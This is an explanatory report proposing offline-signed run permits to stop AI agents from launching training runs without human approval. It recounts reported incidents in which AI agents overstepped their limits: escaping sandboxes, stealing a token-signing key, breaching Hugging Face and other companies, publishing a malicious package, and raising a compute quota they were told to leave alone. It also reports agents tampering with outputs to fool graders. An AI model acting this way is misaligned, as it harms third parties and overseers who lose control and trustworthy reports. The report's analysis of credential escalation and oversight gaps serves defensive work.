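# Offline-issued identity and provisioning controls for AI training runs and compute clusters

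## How does a training run get its machines, and who can start one?

A training run is a job, or a linked set of jobs, that uses accelerators to create or change a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Accelerators are chips built for neural network arithmetic, mostly GPUs. A large run occupies thousands of them for weeks. Many people share the clusters that contain these chips, so every cluster has a control plane, which is the software that decides who may use which machines and that starts, changes and stops jobs. Its scheduler queues jobs and assigns machines to them. Provisioning is the whole process of turning a request for computing power into machines running a given job.

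Offline-issued provisioning control requires every large training run to have a credential before it can start. People sign the credential on equipment that has no network path to any system an AI agent can run on or write to. An AI agent is a model that works through a long task with tools such as a terminal. The control is meant to prevent an agent from preparing a run and launching it without anyone's approval. Most of the parts exist. Certificate authorities have kept signing keys offline for decades, and schedulers already reject jobs. No published standard appears to combine these parts for training runs, so the full arrangement is still a proposal. Where the control would have to be applied depends on how runs start today.

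### From request to restart

Suppose a cluster has 1,024 machines with eight accelerators each, for a total of 8,192. A researcher wants half of the accelerators, 4,096, for 30 days, or a little under three million accelerator-hours. Two real control planes, Slurm and Kubernetes, illustrate what happens next. Slurm is the scheduler on many university and national supercomputers. Kubernetes, originally developed at Google, manages containers (programs packaged with the files they need) across large numbers of machines.

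A training run begins with a request for machines. In Slurm, the researcher logs in to a shared machine, writes a short script that states how many GPUs the job needs and for how long, and submits it with one command. In Kubernetes, the researcher posts a description of the job to the API server, the program that handles changes to the cluster. Either way, the researcher needs only an account to submit the request. Someone who wants half the cluster, though, will probably have first sent a form or an email to the people in charge of the machines.

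Those people give the approval, and on many research clusters they approve whole projects rather than individual jobs. For example, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, lends a cluster of 256 GPUs to outside researchers. As of September 2025, CAIS accepted new outside applications only from researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, according to its *Compute Cluster* page. Under the rules in place in November 2025, CAIS staff approved each project in advance, the lead researcher could add up to four collaborators, and projects came up for review around February, June and October. Jobs were limited to 48 hours, but researchers could message the staff to ask for longer, and the staff decided case by case.

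Some of that may have changed. The newer guide, CAIS's *Getting Started*, still tells the lead researcher to get approval from an administrator, but CAIS's *GPU jobs* gives no maximum job time, so it is safest to treat the 48-hour limit as the rule in late 2025. The limit was not unusual, since King's College London's *Scheduler policy* sets the same one on the university's own cluster.

The rules of November 2025 also put no cap on the number of GPUs or GPU-hours for an approved project. Once staff had reviewed the project, its jobs needed no further review unless they ran longer than two days. The rules forbade work outside the approved project, and users caught doing it could be suspended, but Slurm cannot tell whether a job fits a research proposal. A standing quota is the computing power that an identity may use without a new approval, and its size varies widely between clusters. At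 King's College London, the limit is eight A100 GPUs per user at a time.

Next the researcher needs a credential, a piece of data that proves the researcher's identity to a machine. An administrator or an automated identity service issues it using a cryptographic key that the rest of the cluster trusts.

The scheduler allocates machines. It needs permission to reserve any machine in the cluster, and the researcher needs quota and priority. A Slurm job stays pending until enough machines are free and its priority is high enough. CAIS has calculated that priority from the size of the job, the time it has waited and how much the group has used the cluster compared with other groups. In Kubernetes, the scheduler assigns each pod, a group of one or more containers, to a machine. Our run may have to wait because it needs 512 machines at once.

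The control plane then accepts or refuses the job before it starts, a step called admission. Kubernetes puts every request to create something through three checks in a fixed order. Authentication establishes who sent the request. Authorisation determines whether that identity may perform this action on this kind of object. In the documentation's example, a user called Bob may read pods in one project's area of the cluster but may not change anything. Admission control inspects the contents of the request, such as the number of accelerators and the program to run, and can modify or reject it. *Access Control*, a page from the Swiss academic network operator Switch, summarises the three checks as "Who are you?", "Are you allowed to do this?" and "Does this follow the rules?"

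A request needs only one authentication method to succeed and one authorisation module to approve it, but a single refusal at admission is enough to reject it. A cluster owner can therefore add a condition on training runs at admission without rewriting everyone's permissions. Slurm clusters can also refuse jobs. On the second phase of Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer, a submission fails immediately if it would take a user past a limit, such as 512 jobs waiting or running, according to Isambard's *Job scheduling* page. Both the admission check and the Slurm limit check happen at submission, before the scheduler has picked any machines. Allocation and admission can come in either order, provided that both come before the job starts.

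When the run starts, a small program on each of the 512 machines (slurmd in Slurm, the kubelet in Kubernetes) launches the researcher's code. This program has administrator rights on its own machine and acts on orders from the control plane, so it has to verify that each order is genuine. Someone who could fake an order could launch code without going through any of the earlier steps.

The last step is the extension or restart. At least one of 4,096 accelerators is likely to fail during a 30-day run, so the job regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights so far, and resumes from it after a failure. Clusters tend to control extensions more closely than restarts. The University of Wisconsin–Eau Claire's *Determining Resources* page says that staff must approve extra time for a running job. The National Research Platform's *Cluster Policies*, for an American academic Kubernetes cluster,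 say that interactive pods end after six hours unless their owner requests an exception. King's College London advises users whose work does not fit into 48 hours to see whether they can checkpoint it. This is sensible advice, but it means that a time limit on each job does not limit the length of a training run, because fifteen consecutive 48-hour jobs make a 30-day run without an extension.

### Keys, signatures and tokens

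Several of these steps depend on one machine checking a credential from another. There are two quite different ways to do it.

Slurm usually relies on a shared secret for authentication. According to the *Authentication Plugins* page from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, all hosts in a cluster must hold the same cryptographic key, whether they use the older MUNGE service or the plugin included in Slurm since version 23.11. The sender computes a short tag from the message and the key. The receiver repeats the calculation with the same key and compares the two tags. Any machine that can check a credential can therefore also make one, though SchedMD does not state this. On the imagined cluster, the key would be on all 1,024 machines, plus the controller and the login machines. File permissions keep ordinary users from reading it, but an intruder with administrator rights on one machine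 could read it and then create credentials in any user's name.

Digital signatures avoid this. The signer generates two mathematically linked keys. The private key *sk* stays secret, and anyone may have the public key *pk*. To sign a message *m*, the signer computes a signature σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone with the public key can check it by computing Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ), which returns yes or no, and returns no if even one character of *m* has been altered. The security claim is that someone with the public key and any number of genuine signed messages still cannot produce a valid signature on a new message with any practical amount of computing.

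A machine can verify a signature with a public key without holding anything that could create one. All 1,024 machines can therefore carry *pk*, and an intruder who reads it is no closer to forging an order. Offline control depends on this asymmetry, because it allows the key that authorises runs to be kept where no machine in the cluster can reach it.

The asymmetry protects against forgery, but an intruder with enough control over the checking machine doesn't need to forge anything. They can replace *pk* with their own public key or remove the check. The public key must therefore be protected from change, even though it doesn't need to be secret.

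Most everyday credentials are signed statements. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given name, and the body that signs it is a certificate authority. Kubernetes keeps no list of human users to check a name against, and takes the username from whatever valid credential the client presents. Anyone who controls the private key of a certificate authority that the cluster trusts for logins can therefore invent a user, including an administrator. A key whose signature creates valid credentials is called an issuing key.

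A token is a short piece of data that identifies its holder or specifies what they may do, usually with an expiry time. Most tokens require no proof beyond possession, so anyone who copies one can use it until it expires. Programs also need credentials, and a credential that identifies a running program is called a workload identity. In Kubernetes, a program normally gets one through a service account, which is an account for software, and presents the account's signed tokens to the API server.

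Owners of valuable private keys often keep them in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs with a key without releasing it. An HSM prevents theft of the key but not misuse, because any program with permission to call the device can get signatures from it. An agent that gains that permission can sign with the key for as long as the permission lasts, so an HSM on the network gives weaker protection than a key that people keep offline.

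### Whose identity does an agent use?

Researchers log in to the CAIS cluster with a key pair. The cluster has the public key, and the login command points to a file on the researcher's computer that contains the private key. An AI agent running on that computer under the researcher's account can usually read the same file. If it does, it can act as the researcher on the cluster, whether or not anyone decided that it should.

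Some systems deliberately run agents under a user's own account. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a web gateway where scientists use coding agents to build and run computations on shared clusters. When a scientist signs in, the gateway creates a fresh scheduler token for them and puts it in a private workspace. Every process in that workspace, including the agents, runs under the scientist's account with that token, so the scheduler and the audit trail attribute an agent's jobs to the scientist. There is no shared account, and the agent has no privileges that the scientist lacks.

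This approach needed no change to the underlying software, and a facility can judge the agent's jobs by the rules it already applies to people. It has also worked on a small scale. In one case, an agent diagnosed two failed attempts to reconstruct the Event Horizon Telescope's black hole images, rebuilt the missing software with the user's approval, and resubmitted. The third attempt finished all 55 jobs less than an hour after the first failure. But Thareja and colleagues claim no production use at any institution, and report that mostly the developers and their collaborators have used the system. The workflows are also scientific ones that take minutes, far shorter than a 30-day training run.

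To limit the risk of agents submitting whatever they like, the developers set the agent to ask the user before every workflow submission by default, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. The agent must also ask before it writes files outside the project directories, because such a write could change its own permission settings. But these prompts come from the agent software's permission mechanism. The scheduler checks the token, which is valid whether or not the user approved the submission. A process in the workspace that bypassed the prompt could submit jobs directly, and the scheduler would record them as ordinary submissions by the scientist. Users can also attach machines from other clusters where they hold an allocation, and the agent inherits the ability to send work there.

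The alternative is to give the agent its own identity with narrower rights. On the imagined cluster, the agent might get a service account that can read every log, start jobs of up to eight accelerators in one test area, and do nothing else. The control plane could then apply different rules to the researcher and the agent. An administrator could tell the two apart in the logs and cut off the agent without locking out the researcher.

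It is unclear how common this is. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) repeats figures from another source that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities and 45.6% run them on shared keys, but these figures cover businesses in general and are weak evidence about training clusters. The paper's distinction between workload and delegated identities is more useful here. A workload identity proves which process is running and on which machine, but not what the process will do next. A delegated identity records what a person or organisation has authorised the holder to do. Each time the holder passes authority on, for example to a sub-agent, the set of permitted actions should shrink. Otsuka and colleagues find no deployed standard for checking a chain of several such hand-overs.

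Narrow rights are also hard to keep narrow. In Kubernetes, someone who may create pods in one area of a cluster can generally run a pod under any service account in that area and gain that account's rights. The eight-accelerator agent is a small risk if the test area contains only its own account. But if an administrator has left a powerful service account there, the agent can do much more than its written rights allow.

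### End-to-end access

Because written and real authority differ, we count an agent as able to provision machines end-to-end if it can complete every step with authority it holds or can obtain.

An agent's real authority includes what it can obtain as well as what it already has. The set *A*₀ contains the credentials and permissions the agent already has. *A*₁ adds whatever the agent can get by using them: keys in files it can read, tokens from services that issue them on request, and accounts it can create. Repeating this step until it adds nothing new gives *A*\*, the agent's real authority. The agent has end-to-end access if *A*\* contains everything required at each step of at least one path from request to running job.

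Take an agent with the researcher's login, on a cluster with rules like those of CAIS in late 2025. The 30-day run then looks like this:

| Step | What the step demands | How the agent meets the demand |
|---|---|---|
| Request | An account | It submits as the researcher |
| Approval | A decision by staff | Staff approved the project months ago |
| Issue of credentials | A credential the cluster trusts | It uses the researcher's key |
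| Allocation | Quota and priority | It draws on the standing quota, which has no cap, and waits its turn |
| Admission | A job within the limits | It asks for 48 hours |
| Start | A valid order from the control plane | The control plane sends the order |
| Extension or restart | Staff consent to a longer job | It saves a checkpoint and submits the next job |

Every row has an answer, so the agent has end-to-end access. Nothing in the table involves an attack, or even a broken rule that software could detect. A cap like the one at King's College London would help a good deal, because at eight GPUs per user an agent would need 512 accounts to assemble 4,096 GPUs. Whether it could get that many accounts is again a question about *A*\*, and depends on who or what creates them.

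By definition, an agent has end-to-end access if even one path works. Denying that access therefore requires every path, including restarts and small jobs that add up to a large one, to contain a step that needs something outside *A*\* that only people outside the system can supply. An approval in a chat window fails this test if software the agent controls can send it. An administrator's password fails once the agent can get into the administrator's session. A signature from an online HSM fails if the agent can call the HSM or take over a program that does. A signature made with a private key that no networked machine can use passes the test against attacks through computers, though an agent might still persuade the people who hold the key to sign.

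The CAIS case also shows that human approval alone is not enough. Staff reviewed projects, but the review produced a username, which was all that Slurm checked afterwards. For human approval to control what the machines run, it must produce something that identifies the particular run and that the machines can verify but cannot create. A signed statement authorising one specified run within stated limits (a run permit) would meet these requirements, provided that the cluster refuses, at admission or start, any large job without one.

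## What have AI agents done with credentials, and what do developers and governments now require?

In April 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, gave OpenAI's o3 model a quota of 100 units of computing power for a training run and told it not to change the quota. The model raised it to 500, which illustrates that a standing quota only limits an agent that cannot edit it. The test was artificial, and one result is weak evidence of how often agents do this in ordinary work.

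By the summer of 2026 agents had gone a good deal further, and on real systems.

### From a shared credential to a signing key

The best-documented case started in OpenAI's research environment, where in July 2026 the company was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards it uses in its commercial products because they would have hidden what the models could do. Agents escaped the sandboxes and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI later published a technical report with a timeline detailed enough to trace the credentials the agents held at each point.

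| Date (2026) | What the agents held | What it opened | When people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 12 May | A credential for OpenAI's internal store of software packages, shared by many workloads | A place to leave messages for agents in other runs | An OpenAI team saw some of this around 26 May |
| 26 June | Administrator rights over the store | New accounts, and within days the power to run commands on the store | An alert came on 27 June, but responders found the takeover only on 5 July |
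| 10 July | 14 Hugging Face user credentials from a public dataset | Permission to write to Hugging Face's platform | OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July |
| 11–12 July | The service account token of a Hugging Face production program | A route to administrator access on Hugging Face clusters | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July |
| 13 July | The key that signs administrator tokens for OpenAI's store | As many valid administrator tokens as the agents cared to make | OpenAI traced the theft after an alert on 19 July |
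| 19 July | Cloud credentials, then administrator rights over an OpenAI Kubernetes cluster | 956 stored secrets, and a pod with access to its host machine | The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 |

OpenAI gave agents in many separate workloads the same credential so that they could install software packages. Its permissions also allowed writing, and agents used it to leave notes that other agents could read. In late June, agents combined the credential with a flaw in the package store's software to become administrators. OpenAI then removed the shared credential from new workloads, rebuilt the store, and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again through the same service.

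The theft of the signing key matters most for provisioning. A service that issues tokens on request has to keep its signing key where its own software can use it, so agents that could run code inside the store could read the key. They used it to forge an administrator token, which the store accepted. Six days later, agents running on a different model found the key in files the earlier agents had left behind and used it to make a new token. OpenAI points out that these agents did not need to keep a hidden program running in the store, since they could create new administrator credentials at will. Deleting their accounts would not have shut them out while the store still trusted that key.

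At Hugging Face, the damage depended heavily on what each stolen credential could read. One agent obtained a production machine's temporary credentials, which let it view that machine and its pod, but the cluster refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Another agent obtained a service account token that could read a secret for the company's cluster access tool, and that secret led to about 54 Kubernetes destinations. Within 13 hours of first running code in a single pod, agents had administrative access to several clusters and had created their own pods. The first case is some evidence that narrow permissions are worth the trouble, but they didn't protect the clusters because they weren't in place everywhere they were needed.

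People were slow to stop the agents. In the five and a half hours between the alert on 19 July and the first shutdowns, the agents read the 956 secrets, which included credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, and took control of a machine underneath the package store. There had been an earlier chance to intervene after the alert of 27 June, but responders connected the activity to a cyber evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI says that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That may well be right, but the on-call staff in June did not recognise what was happening, and a page only helps if the person who receives it does.

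The timeline contains no unauthorised training run. The agents used computing power without permission when they started pods on other people's machines, but they were looking for answers to test questions. A run permit would not have prevented the break-in, because people at OpenAI had authorised the evaluations in which it began. It might have limited what the agents could launch once they had administrator rights on a cluster, unless those rights also let them switch off the permit check.

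### An open connection and a new account

Anthropic has assessed four incidents, covering seven runs of between 10 and 34 hours each, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four took place in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

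In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 used a disposable email address to register an account on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security vendor's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into third-party accounts and stopped when it realised they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it failed to abort its task.

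The agent widened its authority by creating the PyPI account, which nobody would have predicted from an inventory of existing credentials. A per-user limit like the one at King's College London gives little protection against an agent that can create new identities.

Nobody at Anthropic noticed these incidents as they happened. The company found three of them in July, when it searched about 141,000 transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the Opus 4.6 incident, which dated from January, came to light only in August. Anthropic then searched some 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity. In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga describes other long delays, counting 84 days before OpenAI notified Australia of a breach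 there and about four months before Google confirmed that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May.

Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that Mythos 5 also took a series of unauthorised actions when it was given internet access deliberately. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had connected it to the internet for one of the Institute's own tests.

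### Were the agents after computing power?

An agent can overstep its authority to complete its assigned task, or to get machines for some purpose of its own, such as running copies of itself. Nearly all the published evidence is of the first kind.

The agents at OpenAI were trying to find the answers to their exercises. Across many attempts, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation (22%), and some may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents were more likely to join the discussion the longer OpenAI let them work. Anthropic found no sign that agents had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with each other or tried to evade oversight. Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency, but only to pay for a phone number that it needed to register an email address. In the only case here where an agent directly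 took more computing power, o3 had a training run to complete.

An agent that sought computing power for itself would probably behave differently from OpenAI's agents. It would have a reason to hide, spread its work over many small jobs and wait for a good moment. OpenAI's agents sometimes tampered with their outputs and message logs, but they did so to fool automated graders, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. This evidence does not rule out an agent that deliberately seeks computing power. If such an agent kept its plans out of its written reasoning, it would also be harder to find in transcripts than OpenAI's agents, which spelled out their deceptions there.

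If agents overreach because some training tasks are impossible, developers can fix the tasks. They can also state the limits more clearly, which works for some models. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But Mythos 5 kept taking offensive actions when edited transcripts made the real internet easier to recognise, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, it would take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about applying those rates to the real world.

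An agent's motive matters less for a control on provisioning. If a researcher tells an agent to finish a training run by Friday and the run is behind schedule, the agent has an ordinary reason to seek another thousand GPUs. The same admission check has to stop both this agent and one with plans of its own.

Designers of the check also have to assume a very capable opponent. After July, OpenAI concluded that defenders should expect models to find unknown flaws, raise their own privileges and attack the control environment itself. A cautious designer would go further and assume that an agent on the cluster can eventually read any credential on a networked machine, call any online signing service and become an administrator, since agents did versions of all three in July.

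One objection is that these models were running without their usual protections. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production coding software and instructions cut the models' tendency to compromise out-of-scope infrastructure to less than 1% of the baseline. These protections made the models much less willing to compromise such infrastructure, but no less able. Training clusters are also where developers know least about a model's willingness. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training because alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as its developers intend, is less certain at that stage.

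### Narrower access

Three American agencies responded on 16 October 2026 by jointly publishing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in the training and evaluation of "super intelligence" (SI). The agencies were the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order directs federal agencies to use this term in place of "artificial intelligence". It does not imply a system beyond human ability.

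The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to define the task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. So if an agent obeys hidden instructions that an attacker planted in a web page, the result is not primarily a control incident, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The distinction helps investigators who want to know whether the model itself went wrong, but it is less useful to a cluster owner, because a training run started by a hijacked agent is just as unauthorised as one the agent started without instruction.

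The agencies recommend least privilege for access, meaning that each person or program should have only the rights its task requires. They advise operators to limit agents to the systems and tools they need, discard infrastructure after one use where possible, and allow network connections only to listed destinations. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies single out channels through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. Unmonitored inference is an unauthorised run as this reference defines the term, so the practices address part of the problem of agents claiming machines. The agencies also tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

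In a TechRadar article, Mitiga's co-founder objects that the practices list four layers to monitor (the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network) but omit identity, meaning the tokens, service accounts and access grants through which an agent acts. The July intrusion supports his objection, because an alert about unusual identity-related calls finally exposed it after other monitoring had failed. The agencies do partly address identity, though, by advising operators to revoke any credentials an agent has accessed. ExecutiveGov notes that their document also refers to a separate NIST and CISA report on protecting identity tokens.

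NIST may yet fill the gap. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that more than 400 people attended NIST's workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, where participants discussed stronger governance of the service accounts, credentials and permissions that agents use. The workshop report lists credential revocation among the areas that need more attention. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents.

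OpenAI's plan is strongest on networks. The "research-wide network and access protections" section of the OpenAI technical report lists four changes, all concerning network connections or the detection of attempts to get round network limits. The plan restricts outbound access to a short list of approved destinations, denies high-risk workloads any direct or indirect internet access, and is meant to stop workloads from altering their own network boundaries. Other changes confine untrusted code to virtual machines, which imitate a separate computer, behind two independent layers of network isolation. The change most relevant to credentials is a reduction in standing privileges, which are rights an account holds even when it isn't using them, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI is also extending its monitoring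 to identity systems and the control plane, where an agent's attempt to claim machines would show up.

Anthropic had begun a company-wide security effort earlier, in April 2026, and about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. According to Anthropic, the company cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data, blocked outbound traffic from its clusters by default, and required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. These substantial changes mainly protect data and weights. An account that cannot read existing model weights may still be able to launch a job that creates new ones.

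In 2024 the American research organisation RAND defined five security levels for protecting model weights from theft. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL5 should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. An agent can train a model on the developer's own cluster without taking the weights anywhere, so protection against theft does not by itself stop an unauthorised run.

The security agencies of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* around 1 May 2026. According to *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026), it covers five kinds of risk, beginning with privilege, and calls for gradual deployment, explicit accountability and human oversight. A passage quoted in the newsletter TinyFish advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly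 and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. These principles also apply to a training cluster, but the guidance predates the July incident and was written for organisations that use agents in critical infrastructure and defence.

### Human approval of runs

Under the agencies' practices, an organisation should carry out a structured risk assessment before it starts a training run, an evaluation or a deployment, and should start or resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. This is close to an approval rule for training. According to National Law Review, one assessment can cover several runs.

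This is sensible, since executives cannot study every job on a busy cluster. But it leaves the same gap as the project approvals at CAIS, because an agent can submit an extra run under an approved programme unless the organisation adds another check. The practices are voluntary, although National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct.

OpenAI has proposed a more demanding standard. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, and OpenAI's agents picked up some of the habits behind the July incident during such training. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear,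 Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and trace them to safety-critical industries. OpenAI would apply them earlier, to training itself, but calls full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubted that the proposal would be enough but thought full implementation would put developers "miles ahead" of where they were. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, which could in principle turn one company's guidelines into a common rule.

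By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. It now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Many training runs can take place within the research stage, so a review between stages doesn't determine who may start the next run.

The rules are also generally weak on internal models. The model behind most of the July activity was never meant for the public, so rules that apply only on release would not have covered it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models deployed externally. It applies to internal deployment only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets round oversight. The July incident looks like that kind of risk, but it is less clear that a model undergoing evaluation counts as deployed. OpenAI has since extended monitoring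 to all internal deployments that use tools. Anthropic is building controls to prevent its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than its new standard.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown that people can hold back training. In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also stopped research workloads in which models could run code or use internet-connected tools, then assessed each one before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security. That is the closest these accounts come to approval of individual jobs, though it was a response to an emergency. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Earlier in the year it had also frozen changes to all its production environments, the simulated tasks used in reinforcement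 learning, and afterwards every repaired environment needed a new certification before it could enter a training run. The certification applies to the environment and doesn't cover who may start a run or how many machines it may use.

On 20 July OpenAI configured its systems to refuse the evaluation at the centre of the incident, and it is now developing tools to halt evaluations by workload, agent or task type. These controls block only what someone has identified as dangerous, so anything else can still start. Requiring a run permit would reverse that default by blocking every run that had not been approved.

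### Offline issue of the authority to run

Developers and governments agree on least privilege and are moving towards human approval, at least for the most capable models. The OpenAI technical report and the Anthropic post of 31 August contain no commitment to issue credentials offline, by signing the authorisation for a training run on equipment that agents cannot reach. The summaries of the agencies' ten practices in National Law Review and The Vanguard USA do not list such a measure either.

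Several of the measures do rest on a related idea, that a control should be out of reach of whatever it controls. Anthropic asks outside evaluators to keep its API keys outside the sandbox. The agencies want monitors and logs that agents cannot touch. OpenAI is trying to prevent workloads from changing their own network limits. In each case, however, the protected item is still on a networked machine behind a software boundary. OpenAI's package store was also behind such a boundary, and the agents using it needed to exploit only one flaw to reach its signing key.

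OpenAI could not simply have taken that key offline, because a package store issues tokens all day and needs its key available. Large training runs start far less often, so it is at least feasible to keep the key for those in a safe and have people sign each approval by hand.

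## What does it mean to issue credentials offline?

"Offline issuance" can refer to at least three arrangements, and an agent that controls every networked machine can do much more under some than under others.

### Offline roots, batches and single runs

Certificate authorities commonly keep their root key offline. Every year or so, people take the key out, use it to sign a certificate for an online issuer, and lock the key away again. The issuer is a server whose own key signs the credentials that people and programs use every day. Each of the 1,024 machines on the imagined cluster stores only the root's public key. When a machine receives a credential, it verifies the root's signature on the issuer's certificate, then the issuer's signature on the credential. If an intruder steals the issuer's key, people can use the root key to certify a replacement without changing the root's public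 key on every machine.

This arrangement protects the root key but does little to protect the cluster. An agent doesn't need the root key if it can request a credential from the online issuer, or take over a program that is entitled to request one. The issuer signs the credential, and the cluster accepts it because both signatures are genuine. The issuer's signature is therefore part of *A*\*, the set of everything the agent holds or can obtain.

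Batch signing removes the online issuer. People sign a stock of credentials in one session, each with its own start and end date, and the cluster uses each one when its start date arrives. An agent can use whatever is in the stock but cannot create more. Suppose the stock contains twelve weekly credentials, each good for any job of up to 4,096 accelerators. The agent's computing power is then capped, but at more than eight million accelerator-hours, nearly three times what the 30-day run needs.

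With per-run signing, people sign a separate statement identifying each large run. An agent can copy the statement, but the copy authorises only the run that people have already approved, and the cluster can refuse to accept the same statement twice. People may still sign six statements in one sitting, but this differs from batch signing, where whoever uses a credential chooses which run it authorises.

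| Arrangement | What people sign offline | What an agent in control of the network can start | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline root | A certificate for an online issuer | Any run the issuer can authorise | Common among certificate authorities |
| Batch signing | Dated credentials for later use | Any run that fits a credential in the stock | In use at the root of the internet's name system |
| Per-run signing | A statement naming one run | Only approved runs, if the cluster enforces the check | A proposal, as far as training runs are concerned |

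### A key ceremony, step by step

A key ceremony is a scripted, witnessed procedure in which several people use an offline issuing key. The best-known example protects the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures to DNS so that computers can detect forged answers. These signatures form a chain that starts with the root zone's key signing key (KSK). ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names and addresses, manages this key (ICANN, 2026).

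ICANN uses the DNS root's key signing key (KSK) only to sign short lists of other public keys. Verisign, an American company, holds the matching private keys and uses them to sign the root zone. The DNS root therefore combines an offline root key with batch signing.

ICANN holds about four ceremonies a year, alternating between Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Branscombe (2026), in *Key change*, pictures an August ceremony in El Segundo. For most of the KSK's history, a ceremony has gone roughly like this, although some details may have changed with ICANN's recent move to new HSMs:

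1. Verisign sends ICANN a request that lists the public keys it plans to use in the coming quarter.
2. Staff, witnesses and key holders sign in and enter a secured room. One safe contains the HSM and a laptop, and another contains the smart cards that activate the HSM. No single employee can open both.
3. At least three of the site's seven key holders, who come from outside ICANN, unlock their own deposit boxes and take out their cards. They check the number on each tamper-evident bag against the record of the previous ceremony.
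4. The administrator connects the HSM to the laptop, which has no hard disk, and starts the laptop from a disc. Everyone compares the disc's hash with the published one. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing the file changes the hash.
5. The key holders' cards activate the HSM.
6. The administrator loads Verisign's request from a USB stick. The laptop displays the hash of the request, and a Verisign employee reads out the hash of the original for everyone to compare.
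7. The HSM signs, and the administrator copies the signatures to a USB stick for Verisign.
8. Staff seal the cards and equipment in new numbered bags and lock them away. ICANN broadcasts the ceremony and publishes the script, including any departures from it.

One ceremony produces enough signatures for about three months. Each signature is valid for roughly three weeks, and their dates are staggered, so Verisign can publish them in turn without another ceremony. DNS can therefore run continuously even though people can use its most important key for only a few hours each quarter.

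ICANN has also planned for the loss of both sites by keeping an encrypted backup of the key. Seven other people hold shares of the secret that unlocks it, and five shares are enough. PortSwigger's *Important insights gleaned from first-ever root key roll, says ICANN* described the backup more simply in 2018 as distributed among seven keyholders.

Two features of the ceremony would transfer well to a training cluster. First, it requires people to open boxes and insert cards, so an agent that controlled ICANN's entire office network still could not produce a signature. Second, it is filmed and involves several people from other organisations, so a dishonest employee would have to deceive or recruit them on camera.

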